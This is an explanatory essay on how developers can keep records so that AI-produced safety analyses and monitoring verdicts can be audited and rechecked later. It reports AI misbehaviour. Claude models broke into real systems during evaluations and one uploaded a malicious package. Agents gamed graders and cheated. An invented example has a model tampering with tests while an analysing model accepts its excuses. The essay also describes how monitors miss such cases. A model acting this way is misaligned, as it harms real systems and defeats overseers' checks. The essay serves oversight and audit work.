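# Keeping records so that AI-generated safety analyses can be rechecked later

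## Why a safety conclusion reached by an AI may have to be rechecked

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test each one for dangerous behaviour before release and publish a written judgment of its risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a document called a system card with every release. In February 2026 it also began publishing broader risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. These documents contain safety conclusions, which are claims about a model's risk that a decision depends on, such as "the risk of sabotage is low".

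AI models now do a growing share of the reading, scoring and writing behind safety conclusions. If someone has reason to doubt a conclusion a year or two later, the developer's staff may be unable to explain how the AI reached it, because none of them did the reading. A regulator or auditor then depends on whatever the developer recorded at the time about which model did the analysis, how it was set up, what it received and what it wrote along the way.

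### Evaluations, transcripts and graders

A safety evaluation puts a model, called the model under test, into a prepared situation and records what it does. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the model is given a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to find a piece of secret text on that machine. It writes some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command, gets the result back, and repeats these steps until it finds the text or runs out of time.

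A transcript is the stored text of one such run: the prompts, the model's messages, its commands to outside tools and the results. Transcripts can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed a run of its model Claude Mythos 5 that contained about 1,880 actions. Developers measure transcript length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes, each about three quarters of an English word.

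The transcripts then have to be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use three kinds of scorer. A rule-based scorer checks for a match or compares probabilities, a judge-based scorer is a language model that grades free-form answers, and a trajectory-based scorer grades the transcript of a whole multi-turn run. A language model used for scoring is called an AI grader. Anyone can reapply a matching rule to the stored answers years later, but an AI grader's score also depends on which model did the grading, its instructions and, to some extent, chance. Some of the AI agents that Chen and colleagues studied tried to exploit this chance variation by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

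### Where AI models already do the analysis

The model that reads the evidence and produces the safety conclusion can be called the analysing model. It may also be the model under test.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. To find out whether there were more such cases, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic knew of by then and no others of similar or worse severity. No team of people could have reached this safety conclusion by reading the transcripts. Anthropic also cautioned that its assessment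 of the incidents as a whole had relied heavily on AI graders and that it could not check all their output by hand.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains another case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company found that for eleven months its biological-weapons filters had not covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the humans had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to probe the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were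 mostly short. Because people read only 92 transcripts, the conclusion about the rest depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones from the human side of each conversation.

Routine monitoring divides the work in the same way. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which Claude models read a large share of Claude's activity inside the company, a second stage filters and summarises their alarms, and researchers look at about 50 cases a week.

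There are fewer published examples of AI models writing the assessment itself. For the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, chat channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 wrote that the section was candid overall but that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism with the report.

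In a study by Chen and colleagues, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to counter failures such as deception. The agents had to write a short paper on each method before any results existed, because they produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. One Opus 4.8 monitor read the code and approved or rejected it, while another checked the paper against the code. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, about 38, and excluded them.

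### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer has a new model carry out 10,000 long programming tasks and stores the transcripts, each 200,000 tokens long, for a total of two billion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read one transcript and 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years, to read them all.

The developer therefore gives the transcripts to an analysing model, which flags 12 in which the model under test tampered with tests, for instance by rewriting an automated check so that faulty code would pass. The analysing model classifies these cases as minor and rates the risk of sabotage as low, and the developer releases the tested model. Eighteen months later, users catch the released model tampering with tests in real work, and it emerges that the analysing model had wrongly cleared 20 other transcripts.

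So the analysing model had found 12 of at least 32 cases. Tampering occurred in at least 0.32% of runs, not the 0.12% the assessment had implied. An ordinary spot check would probably not have caught this. If staff had reread 100 of the 9,988 cleared transcripts at random, they would have had about an 18% chance of drawing even one of the 20 missed cases. For a 95% chance, they would have had to reread roughly 1,400 transcripts, or 14,000 hours' worth.

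Real safety analyses are more extensive than this example. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines one about Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

Knowing that 20 transcripts slipped through does not tell an investigator why. Several explanations fit, and each has a counterpart in 2026:

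- The tampering may never have reached the analysing model. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident.
- The analysing model may have seen the tampering and accepted the excuse that came with it. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, it found that they would have missed the most serious of its incidents, because the model's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation.
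- A first pass may have raised the alarm and a later step dropped it. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and in two cases it also loses most of the true ones.

If the transcripts never arrived, the surrounding software needs fixing, but if the analysing model accepted excuses, every other conclusion it helped to produce is also in doubt.

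### What reopens a conclusion

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the assumptions behind each finding, treating the finding as expired if a key assumption fails, and doing a new review after a serious incident or a new release.

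The clearest reason to recheck a safety conclusion is an incident, which may happen at another company. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure (its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models). The earliest break-in Anthropic had found at that point dated from April, but in August it found one from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for months before another company's accident prompted it to look.

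A conclusion may also have to be rechecked because the original analysis was flawed. Anthropic's February risk report rated a risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms. In August, The Next Web reports, the company changed that rating to low. Smaller errors matter too. Sixteen days after publishing the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the description of one benchmark, which included a grading change that was not yet in place in the published runs. Anyone who had tried to reproduce those scores from the description would have used the wrong grader.

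The defect may also lie in the analysing model. An outside summary of an Anthropic system card, *Section 4b*, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 did so measurably, while for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. If such a bias were discovered only after release, it would call into question every score the model had given, which is more work than a careless human analyst would spoil.

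A safety conclusion may need rechecking when methods improve, even if the evidence stays the same. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It had withdrawn that account by September, after its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence the models saw and checked whether their actions changed. Signs that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions unless they were unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The revision took about six weeks, and the transcripts and models were still available.

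The last reason is disputes with outsiders, which can start long after a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that wrongful-death suits against major AI companies have multiplied. A court hearing such a suit may well want to know what the developer concluded about the model before release, and on what evidence.

How well outsiders can recheck a conclusion also depends on what they get to see. METR had non-public material when it judged, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" risk rating. Casar asked for the logs of the July incidents but did not get them. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour.

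### Questioning the analyst afterwards

When someone doubts a human analyst's judgment, an investigator can ask the analyst about it. The answer may be self-serving or hazy, but it comes from the person who made the judgment and who can be held to that answer.

The model that produced a safety analysis may be unavailable when someone wants to recheck it. Developers retire older models or restrict access to them. Casar notes that OpenAI quarantined the internal model at the centre of its own incident. A model's age is an obstacle even if the model is still available. Anthropic has studied the January break-in less deeply than the other three, partly because it found that one last and partly because the model was an early version of an older Claude, trained on a significantly different mix of tasks. Anthropic's study came only eight months after the break-in, whereas the gap in the invented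 example is eighteen months.

Even a model that is still available has no memory of the analysis, because a language model starts each session with only its training and the text it receives. The agents used by Chen and colleagues started afresh at every iteration, and their only record of what they had already tried was a file of notes.

An AI can also give a different account each time it is asked. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while insisting in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic cut the transcript off at many points and inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on the plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real impact. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the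 model published the package it was close to zero. Describing the question as a private note that the operators would not read raised the rate of acknowledgement from 13% to 27%. When the model had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it took the admission back in 56% of cases.

In these experiments, the model under test explains its own conduct, and Anthropic says the effect of the private note is not large. A model asked about its reading of another model's transcript might be more consistent, but the experiments do not measure that.

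Anthropic could ask about action 250 only because it had the text up to action 250 and could load it back into the same model. In the invented example, an auditor who asks the analysing model why it cleared a transcript, without reloading the original text, will get a fluent answer with no connection to the original reading.

If the developer has kept the whole session, the auditor is in some ways better off than with a human analyst. The auditor can restart the session many times from just before the model made its judgment, changing one detail each time. The stored chain of thought is also more complete than the working notes most people leave, although Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything that drives their answers. If the model is no longer available, the auditor can still reread the record or have other models or people analyse the evidence afresh.

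## Three ways to recheck an analysis, and what each one needs

An auditor can recheck a stored safety analysis in three ways. People may call any of them "reproducing" the analysis, which can cause confusion because each requires different records and settles a different question.

*Re-reading* means checking the conclusion using the stored record, without calling any model again. The auditor follows each step from the evidence to the conclusion and looks for errors, such as a transcript that the analysing model misread or a total that does not add up. A script can check the arithmetic.

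*Re-running* means giving the same inputs to the same model in exactly the same configuration and comparing the new results with the old ones. The configuration is everything that affects the output apart from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), including its instructions, its sampling settings and the software around it.

*Fresh analysis* means answering the same safety question again from the original evidence, with another model or with people, and reusing nothing else from the original analysis.

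| What the developer kept | Re-reading | Re-running | Fresh analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the criteria (what counts as tampering, what counts as "low") | needed | needed | needed |
| The transcripts that the analysing model received | needed | needed | needed |
| Transcripts that the developer held but did not pass on | needed, to spot gaps | not needed | needed |
| Intermediate outputs: scores, notes, chain of thought | needed | for comparison | not needed |
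| The configuration | helps to explain the outputs | needed | not needed |
| A working copy of the analysing model | not needed | needed | not needed |

An auditor with two billion tokens to re-read will probably want an AI to help. By these definitions, the AI's reading is a fresh analysis, though only of the record, so the auditor has to keep records of what the AI did.

### A case from medicine

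*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stored model output from new model output in a study whose results depend heavily on AI graders. The study tested an AI system that helps doctors plan treatment. With or without the system's help, 250 physicians wrote a total of 2,250 treatment plans. Three AI models then scored every plan three times, for 20,250 scorings in all, using rules written by a panel of 20 senior physicians. Physicians who had the system's help scored 12.87 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who worked unaided.

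The researchers linked each input to the output, the scoring request, the grader's raw response and the final figures. Anyone with the files can recalculate the figures from the stored responses. The researchers distinguish this from a new call to an outside model, which can give a different answer because the provider has updated the model or because of chance. They do not expect a new call to reproduce the wording. In the terms used here, recalculation is a form of re-reading. A new call is a re-run only if the provider still serves the same model in the same configuration. Otherwise it is a fresh analysis, even though the model has the same name.

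The study also shows that missing records can limit what researchers can conclude from results, even when the results can be recomputed. In one comparison the system's plans averaged between 94.71 and 97.72 points, depending on the grader and the rival, while plans from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 53.16 and 74.34. Anyone with the stored scores can recompute these averages. But the researchers had not kept the full instructions they gave the three rival models, so nobody can check whether the rivals had an equal chance, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they did. They had also lost part of the random state of the program that assigned cases to physicians, so they do not call the study a fully reproducible randomised trial. In another test, which altered details of the cases, they could not establish from their records that the same model snapshot had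 handled both the original and the altered versions.

### How far re-reading reaches

Re-reading can check only what the stored text covers. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of an AI pipeline with several stages, published its counts and metrics but not the raw prompts and responses, so readers can recompute every figure but cannot check whether any single score fits the answer it belongs to. For one experiment, *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) released the original response text behind 600 results, including nine responses that the study's program had failed to parse, so an outsider can repeat the parsing and scoring as well as the statistics. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), which had AI models act as simulated people, a single command verifies 4,916 stored runs without any live model calls.

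Some developers will want to keep less than the full text. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) by default stores only a hash of each prompt and response, because its designers wanted to hold as little data as possible. A hash is a short string computed from the text that changes if the text changes. An auditor who gets the text from somewhere else can use the hash to confirm that it is the right text, but cannot recover the text from the hash.

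Recalculation by script will catch a parsing error or a wrong total, but not a grader's misjudgment of a transcript, because the script uses the grader's verdict as input. To catch a misjudgment, someone has to read the transcript next to the verdict.

### Warranted then, or true now

A regulator who doubts a safety conclusion may be asking whether it was warranted, meaning that the evidence the developer held at the time supported it, or whether it is true. A warranted conclusion can be false, for example if a model behaves well in every test but tampers with its users' code after release. If an analysing model clears every transcript without opening it, its conclusion is unwarranted but may be true by luck, because the model under test happens to be harmless. The two problems call for different responses, because an unwarranted conclusion points to a fault in how the developer analyses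 evidence, while a false one means that a risky model may be in use today.

Warrant has to be judged against all the evidence the developer held, which may be more than the analysing model received. Suppose that in the invented example a software fault had dropped the 20 missed transcripts before they reached the model. Its rating of "low" would then follow from its inputs. If a regulator judged warrant by those inputs alone, a developer could get more favourable conclusions accepted by supplying less evidence.

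Experiments contradicted Anthropic's withdrawn account of its hacking incidents, which is evidence that the account was false. The company also regretted having relied on Claude's own statements, which is an admission that the account was poorly supported.

We can add invented findings for each way of rechecking to the earlier invented example, which had 12 flagged and 20 wrongly cleared transcripts.

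An auditor spends up to 200 hours re-reading the 20 cleared transcripts alongside the analysing model's notes. In 14 cases, the notes state that the user had asked for the check to be loosened. Those transcripts contain no such request, only a claim by the model under test that there had been one. The auditor can therefore say that the developer's own evidence did not support clearing those 14. The notes on the other six never mention the altered file, and the auditor cannot tell why.

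The auditor then re-runs the analysing model ten times on each of the 20 transcripts. The model clears the same 14 every time and flags the other six in about half of the runs. If it had an even chance of flagging one of the 14, the probability of missing it ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand, so this model consistently accepts the excuse. Its original misses on the other six look more like chance. Strictly, the re-runs answer neither of the regulator's questions. They show how the model behaves as an analyst, which mainly affects how far to trust its other conclusions.

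Finally, a newer model reads all 10,000 transcripts and people check what it flags. They confirm 41 cases of tampering, nine more than were known before. That is 0.41% of runs, more than three times the 0.12% behind the original rating. Of the three exercises, this one comes closest to testing whether the conclusion is true, but it is still limited by the original evidence. The transcripts are a sample of how the model behaves in tests, so a regulator who wants to know how it behaves with customers also needs new evidence.

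### Three hard cases

A re-run that wrongly clears the same 14 transcripts as the original analysis matches it perfectly and repeats all 14 errors. The match makes it unlikely that the original verdict arose by chance, and it is some evidence that nobody altered the verdict afterwards, but it is no evidence that the verdict was right. A single matching run is also only weak evidence that the result is stable, because conclusions can change from run to run. Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 480 AI data analyses for *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* and recommend several independent runs as standard practice.

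A fresh analysis may disagree with the original because the newer model is better. For example, the nine extra cases might involve a kind of tampering that nobody knew to look for when the developer made its decision. The original count would then be wrong, but that alone would not show that the analysis was careless. To judge the analysis, the auditor has to work out whether a competent analyst could have found those cases at the time. The auditor can re-read the nine transcripts, or give them to a strong model from the earlier period, if one is still available, and see whether it finds the tampering.

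Disagreement also doesn't prove that the newer model is right. In one test by Wang and colleagues, two physicians and a panel of three AI models each judged whether treatment plans met 288 requirements. The physicians agreed with each other on about 67% of the requirements, and each physician matched the AI panel's consensus on about 40%. The researchers treated neither side as the gold standard. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* runs several models on the same system and shows the engineer where they disagree instead of averaging their verdicts. That seems the right way to use a fresh analysis here. People can usually settle whether a model rewrote a check by looking at the file, but they may still disagree about whether the rewriting was "minor", however many models read it.

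Agreement between a fresh analysis and the original can also mislead. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models reanalysed published studies. The researchers warn that a model coming close to the published result may have followed a narrower path anchored to the paper, without being more accurate than people who reanalysed the same data. An auditor who commissions a fresh analysis would therefore do well to give the new analyst the question, criteria and evidence, but withhold the original verdict and notes until the analysis is finished.

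Suppose the developer stored the transcripts and the rating of "low" but deleted the analysing model's notes, and a fresh analysis confirms that "low" was right. The conclusion was warranted in the sense that the evidence supported it, but nobody can now show that the original analysis based it on that evidence. A re-run would not fill this gap, because it produces new reasoning, which shows what the model tends to do and not what it did eighteen months earlier. The gap matters to a regulator because the developer will probably use the same procedure for its next conclusion.

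### The experienced auditor

Auditors of companies listed in the United States have a rule for missing reasoning in *AS 1215*, the audit documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). If gaps in the file suggest that work may not have been done, the auditor must show, with persuasive evidence from elsewhere, that the firm carried out sufficient procedures, obtained sufficient evidence and reached appropriate conclusions. An oral explanation may clarify written evidence but is not enough alone. The developer in the last case fails this test because its fresh analysis supports the conclusion but doesn't show that the original procedures were carried out.

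The same standard contains a test of whether a record is good enough. In the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, the file must let "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" understand what the auditors did, when and how extensively, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. That auditor must also be able to find out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor is one who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and the accounting and auditing issues relevant to it.

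US government auditors had long followed a similar rule before the Board existed, because reviewers who had taken no part in an audit examined it afterwards, as the appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* explains. When the Board proposed the test, some commenters argued that only a partner with many years of experience could follow a whole audit. The Board settled on a less senior reader, who knows less and so needs more explanation in the file.

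An argument for applying this test to AI-generated safety analyses can run as follows.

1. The test exists because someone who took no part in the work has to judge it later from the file. A regulator rechecking a safety conclusion is in that position. So are the developer's own staff, if an AI did the reading.
2. Where nobody can give a reliable account afterwards, the file has to supply the explanation. The Board cites staff turnover and inaccurate oral explanations. An analysing model has no memory of the work at all.
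3. The file should be fuller where the work involved more judgment and where the risk of error is greater, both of which the Board lists as factors. Calling 12 cases of tampering "minor" and a risk "low" is mostly judgment.
4. There are people who know the field well enough to follow such a file without having taken part.
5. A record of an AI safety analysis is therefore good enough when an experienced evaluator with no connection to it could understand what the analysing model was given, what it did, what it found and how the conclusion follows.

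Financial auditing already has some guidance on documenting the use of AI tools. *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), suggests that the audit file may need to include the version of the tool and the model, any configuration by the team, and the data or prompts the team entered. In the FRC's worked example, however, the AI only picks out unusual bookkeeping entries, and human auditors follow up each one and draw the conclusion. The example lends less support to cases where the AI also draws the conclusion.

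The standard presumes that a person answers for the work, but it can still apply to an analysis done by a model. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, says in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* that people remain accountable for audit quality, and a model cannot lose a licence as an auditor can. But auditors already rely on work they did not do. If an appraiser values a building, the Board expects the auditor who uses the valuation to make sure that the file documents it adequately. A developer can likewise record both the model that did the analysis and the person who adopted its conclusion.

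Premise 2 is more doubtful, because an explanation that the analysing model wrote about its own work may be false. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists fabrication and omission among the ways language models' outputs fail. An experienced reader could understand a fabricated account fully and be satisfied with it. The remedy is to keep a record of what the model read and did alongside what it wrote, so that the reader can compare them. In its 2025 guidance, the FRC accepts a less detailed record of the tool if the team has checked all its outputs against the cited sources. That allowance does not apply to the invented example, because nobody could do those checks for 10,000 transcripts.

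The Board also does not require auditors to document every interim conclusion or preliminary views based on incomplete information. They need not keep information that at first seemed to contradict the conclusion if that information turned out to be wrong and they resolved the contradiction satisfactorily. A developer that copied these exemptions could delete an alarm that a first pass raised and a later step dismissed, even though the dismissal may have been the mistake.

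The exemptions exist largely because commenters complained about the labour of writing everything down, but a model doing an analysis has already written its notes. Keeping them requires storage and handling, which is probably a smaller burden. So the test still applies to AI analyses, but the exemptions mostly do not. The Board's rule that auditors must keep information contradicting their final conclusions on significant matters suits AI analyses better.

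Scale is a harder problem. An outsider can read much of a financial audit's file, but not much of the 10,000 transcripts in the invented example. Auditors have long used sampling when they cannot read everything, and the standard requires them to identify the items they inspected, for instance every fortieth invoice from a given starting number. An analysing model inspects every transcript, so its record has to let the reader retrieve any transcript together with the model's verdict on it. The reader then understands the procedure and a sample of its results, which is less than the standard's wording suggests.

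Premise 4 is the weakest. Brundage and colleagues say that there are few technical experts and that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. A financial auditor reading another's file knows which accounting rules the figures must satisfy, but two experienced evaluators could understand a sabotage assessment completely and still disagree about whether its evidence amounts to "low".

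Developers may also hesitate to give such readers access. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find that access to technical material such as logs, evaluations and code improves assurance but also raises the risk of leaks. Their proposals include tiered access and clean rooms, where auditors can examine material under controlled conditions.

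The test can still be applied without agreed criteria, because it requires only that the reader understand, but passing it is then worth less. A developer can reduce the problem by writing down its criteria before the analysis starts, so that a later reader can at least judge the conclusion by the developer's own standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors pre-register the questions, metrics and criteria for success before anyone knows the results.

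### Understanding the work, or being able to repeat it

Brundage and colleagues model an oversight body for AI auditors on the PCAOB, but they set a stricter documentation standard than its experienced-auditor test. An auditor should document processes and methods well enough that another auditor or an oversight body "could reproduce the approach and verify the results". The record should cover the procedures, the evidence, the criteria and the reasoning behind key judgments. Other auditors with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, except where a technique is unique to the original auditor.

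They address this to auditors, not to the developers whose claims are audited. It seems reasonable to extend it to a model that does the analysis, since the model does reading that an auditor would otherwise do. The EU's Code of Practice has its own definition of reproducibility.

If a developer keeps every transcript, instruction and note but deletes the analysing model, an experienced outsider can understand the analysis but can't re-run it. If the developer keeps the model and a script that reproduces the "low" result, but no notes, an outsider can verify the result but can't learn why the model reached it. The readable record is more useful for rechecking a judgment. In the invented example, the notes exposed the 14 mistakes, while a matching re-run would have repeated them.

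Under this wording, a new analysis that follows the documented method with another model could count as reproducing the approach, even if its text differs from the original. But the paper does not define "similar" conclusions. Anthropic moved one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" within six months, and whether a recheck succeeds could depend on whether those two ratings count as similar.

US auditors must keep their files for seven years. A developer could keep a readable record of an AI analysis for that long without much technical difficulty, but keeping the model that did the analysis usable would be harder. Once that model is unavailable, an auditor can repeat the approach only with a different one. If the results differ, the auditor can still read the disputed transcripts to look for the cause, but can no longer test whether the old model would reach the same verdict again.

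## Recording which model did the analysis and how it was set up

An auditor who wants to re-run an analysis needs to know which model to run. The product name isn't enough, because developers update models without changing their names. Many also offer an alias, a short name that always points to the newest version. A log that contains only the alias shows what the developer's program requested, but not which model responded. Wang and colleagues had this problem in their lung cancer study.

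### The file that ran

The hash of a model's weights file identifies the model exactly, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer that records the hash on the day of the analysis can show years later that a stored copy is the same model. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026), which used two small public models to audit websites, identifies each model by a 40-character code for one fixed revision of its files.

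The hash has to be of the file that actually ran. Before deploying a model, developers often quantize it, storing its weights in fewer bits (such as 8 or 4 each instead of 16) to save memory and time. The quantized file has a different hash from the original, and an auditor can't reliably reproduce that file by quantizing the original again. In tests for *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), about 0.02% of the weights differed noticeably between two untampered builds for Arm processors, and 0.13% to 0.19% differed between a build on an Intel-type processor and the reference. These harmless differences can hide tampering. Depending on the format, the study's statistical test could reliably detect tampering only once 0.005% to 0.05% of the weights had been altered. Developers can avoid this problem by hashing and keeping the quantized file itself.

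A model can perform badly even when its weights file is the right one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites two cases. When several companies served the same open model, Kimi K2, some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on rough measures of how the model called its tools. And for weeks, a bug in Anthropic's serving software kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If an affected model had analysed safety transcripts during those weeks, its judgment would have suffered even though its weights had the correct hash.

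A developer that rents the model that does its analysis from another company can't hash the weights. It can ask for a dated snapshot instead of an alias, and store the time of each request and any version identifier returned. Whether anyone can re-run the analysis then depends on the other company.

### What else to record

The rest of the configuration determines what the model does with the text it gets. The table covers each item, using the invented example of the 10,000 transcripts.

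| Item | What to keep | What its loss would mean in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The full text, with the definitions of "tampering" and "minor" | Nobody can tell whether the instructions led the model to accept the excuse in 14 of the transcripts |
| Sampling settings and seed | The temperature, any limits on which tokens the model may pick, and the seed (the starting value for the random numbers) of each request | A re-run is one more random draw, and checks of the stored text against the weights become weaker |
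| Reasoning budget | The limit on how much the model may write before it answers | A re-run with a larger budget may catch cases that the original had no room to consider, which makes the original look careless |
| Scaffold code | The exact version, including the parts that retry failed requests and extract verdicts | The auditor can't rule out that the program dropped a transcript or misread a verdict |
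| Tools | The version and settings of each tool | A faulty search tool looks like faulty judgment |
| Context compression | The rule for shortening long text, and when it applied | The auditor re-reads 200,000 tokens where the analysing model may have had a summary |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights and of the values that the server caches | A re-run in another format is in effect a slightly different model |
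| Serving software | The name and version of the program that runs the model and of its libraries | A newer version may round differently, and nobody can trace a bug like Anthropic's |
| Hardware | The chip model, the number of chips and how the model was divided among them | The auditor can't reproduce the text exactly, though the results should be close |

Context compression is probably easier for developers to overlook than most of these items. A model can take in only so much text at once, so a scaffold may summarise the early part of a long session to make room for the rest. In the invented example, the notes on six wrongly cleared transcripts never mention the altered file. If the scaffold had compressed those transcripts, the summary might have left out the altered file, giving the model no chance to notice it. Without a record of the compression, an auditor would attribute the miss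 to the model.

The system prompt and the reasoning budget are easier to store, but a developer can adjust them until the answer looks right. Kong and Cao guarded against this by locking their prompts, generation settings and thresholds with a hash before the relevant outputs existed. They later corrected faults in some of their checks and recorded when, without changing the raw outputs. A reader can therefore see which choices came before the results.

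For software, *EigenAI* (2026) requires its operators to fix the exact version of the chip's driver and to identify each container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) by its hash. A tag is less reliable because, like a model alias, it can later be changed to refer to a different image.

### Why identical settings can give different text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling settings determine how it chooses among them. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, but the same request can still produce different text because of how computers round numbers.

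1. A computer keeps a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 4 makes 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 again gives 1,230.
2. The order of the additions therefore matters. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.
3. Each score depends on sums of thousands of numbers. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, may split such a sum into parts and combine the partial results. It chooses how to split according to the size of the whole job.
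4. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are waiting.
5. So other people's requests can slightly change the scores for this one. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can swap them. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on the token it chose.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced the variation to batch size. The usual explanation had been that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. But when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same numbers every time. The result for a row changed when the company multiplied it in a batch of 2,048 rows instead of alone.

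The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company replaced the arithmetic routines, called kernels, with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

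That was a single prompt on one model. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through two open models at temperature zero, sending eight at a time, then 64, then all at once. Changing how many were sent together changed the text of the response on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other. The final answer changed on 33 and 16 problems, or 2.5% and 1.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, staying between 93.7% and 94.0% for the first model, because the changes largely cancelled out.

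For a safety analysis, the changes matter more than the average. If load changed 2.5% of the verdicts on 10,000 transcripts, that would be 250 transcripts, compared with the 12 that the model flagged. The real figure may well be much lower, since most transcripts contain nothing that resembles tampering, but we can't estimate how much lower from the mathematics problems. The figure could also be higher for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, finds that small rounding differences in a reasoning model's first tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

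Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that batch size stopped affecting how a model reads its input once the input passed about 4,000 tokens. Batch size may therefore hardly affect how a model reads a 200,000-token transcript. When the model was writing, however, batch size affected the output more often as the text grew longer, so it could still affect the model's notes and verdict.

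In Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the same model with the same inputs gave identical results, down to the last bit, whenever he held the conditions fixed, and he did not need any special settings. He lists what a developer has to record for this:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights in the form that ran
- how the developer split the model across GPUs
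- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is one whole number per step. If the server mixes reading and writing in the same batch, the developer also has to record each request's length and whether it was in the reading or writing stage.

He also found one source of true randomness. Some kernels for weights stored as integers add results in whatever order they arrive, so their output varied even under fixed conditions. Switching to a different kernel fixed this, which is a good reason to record which kernels ran.

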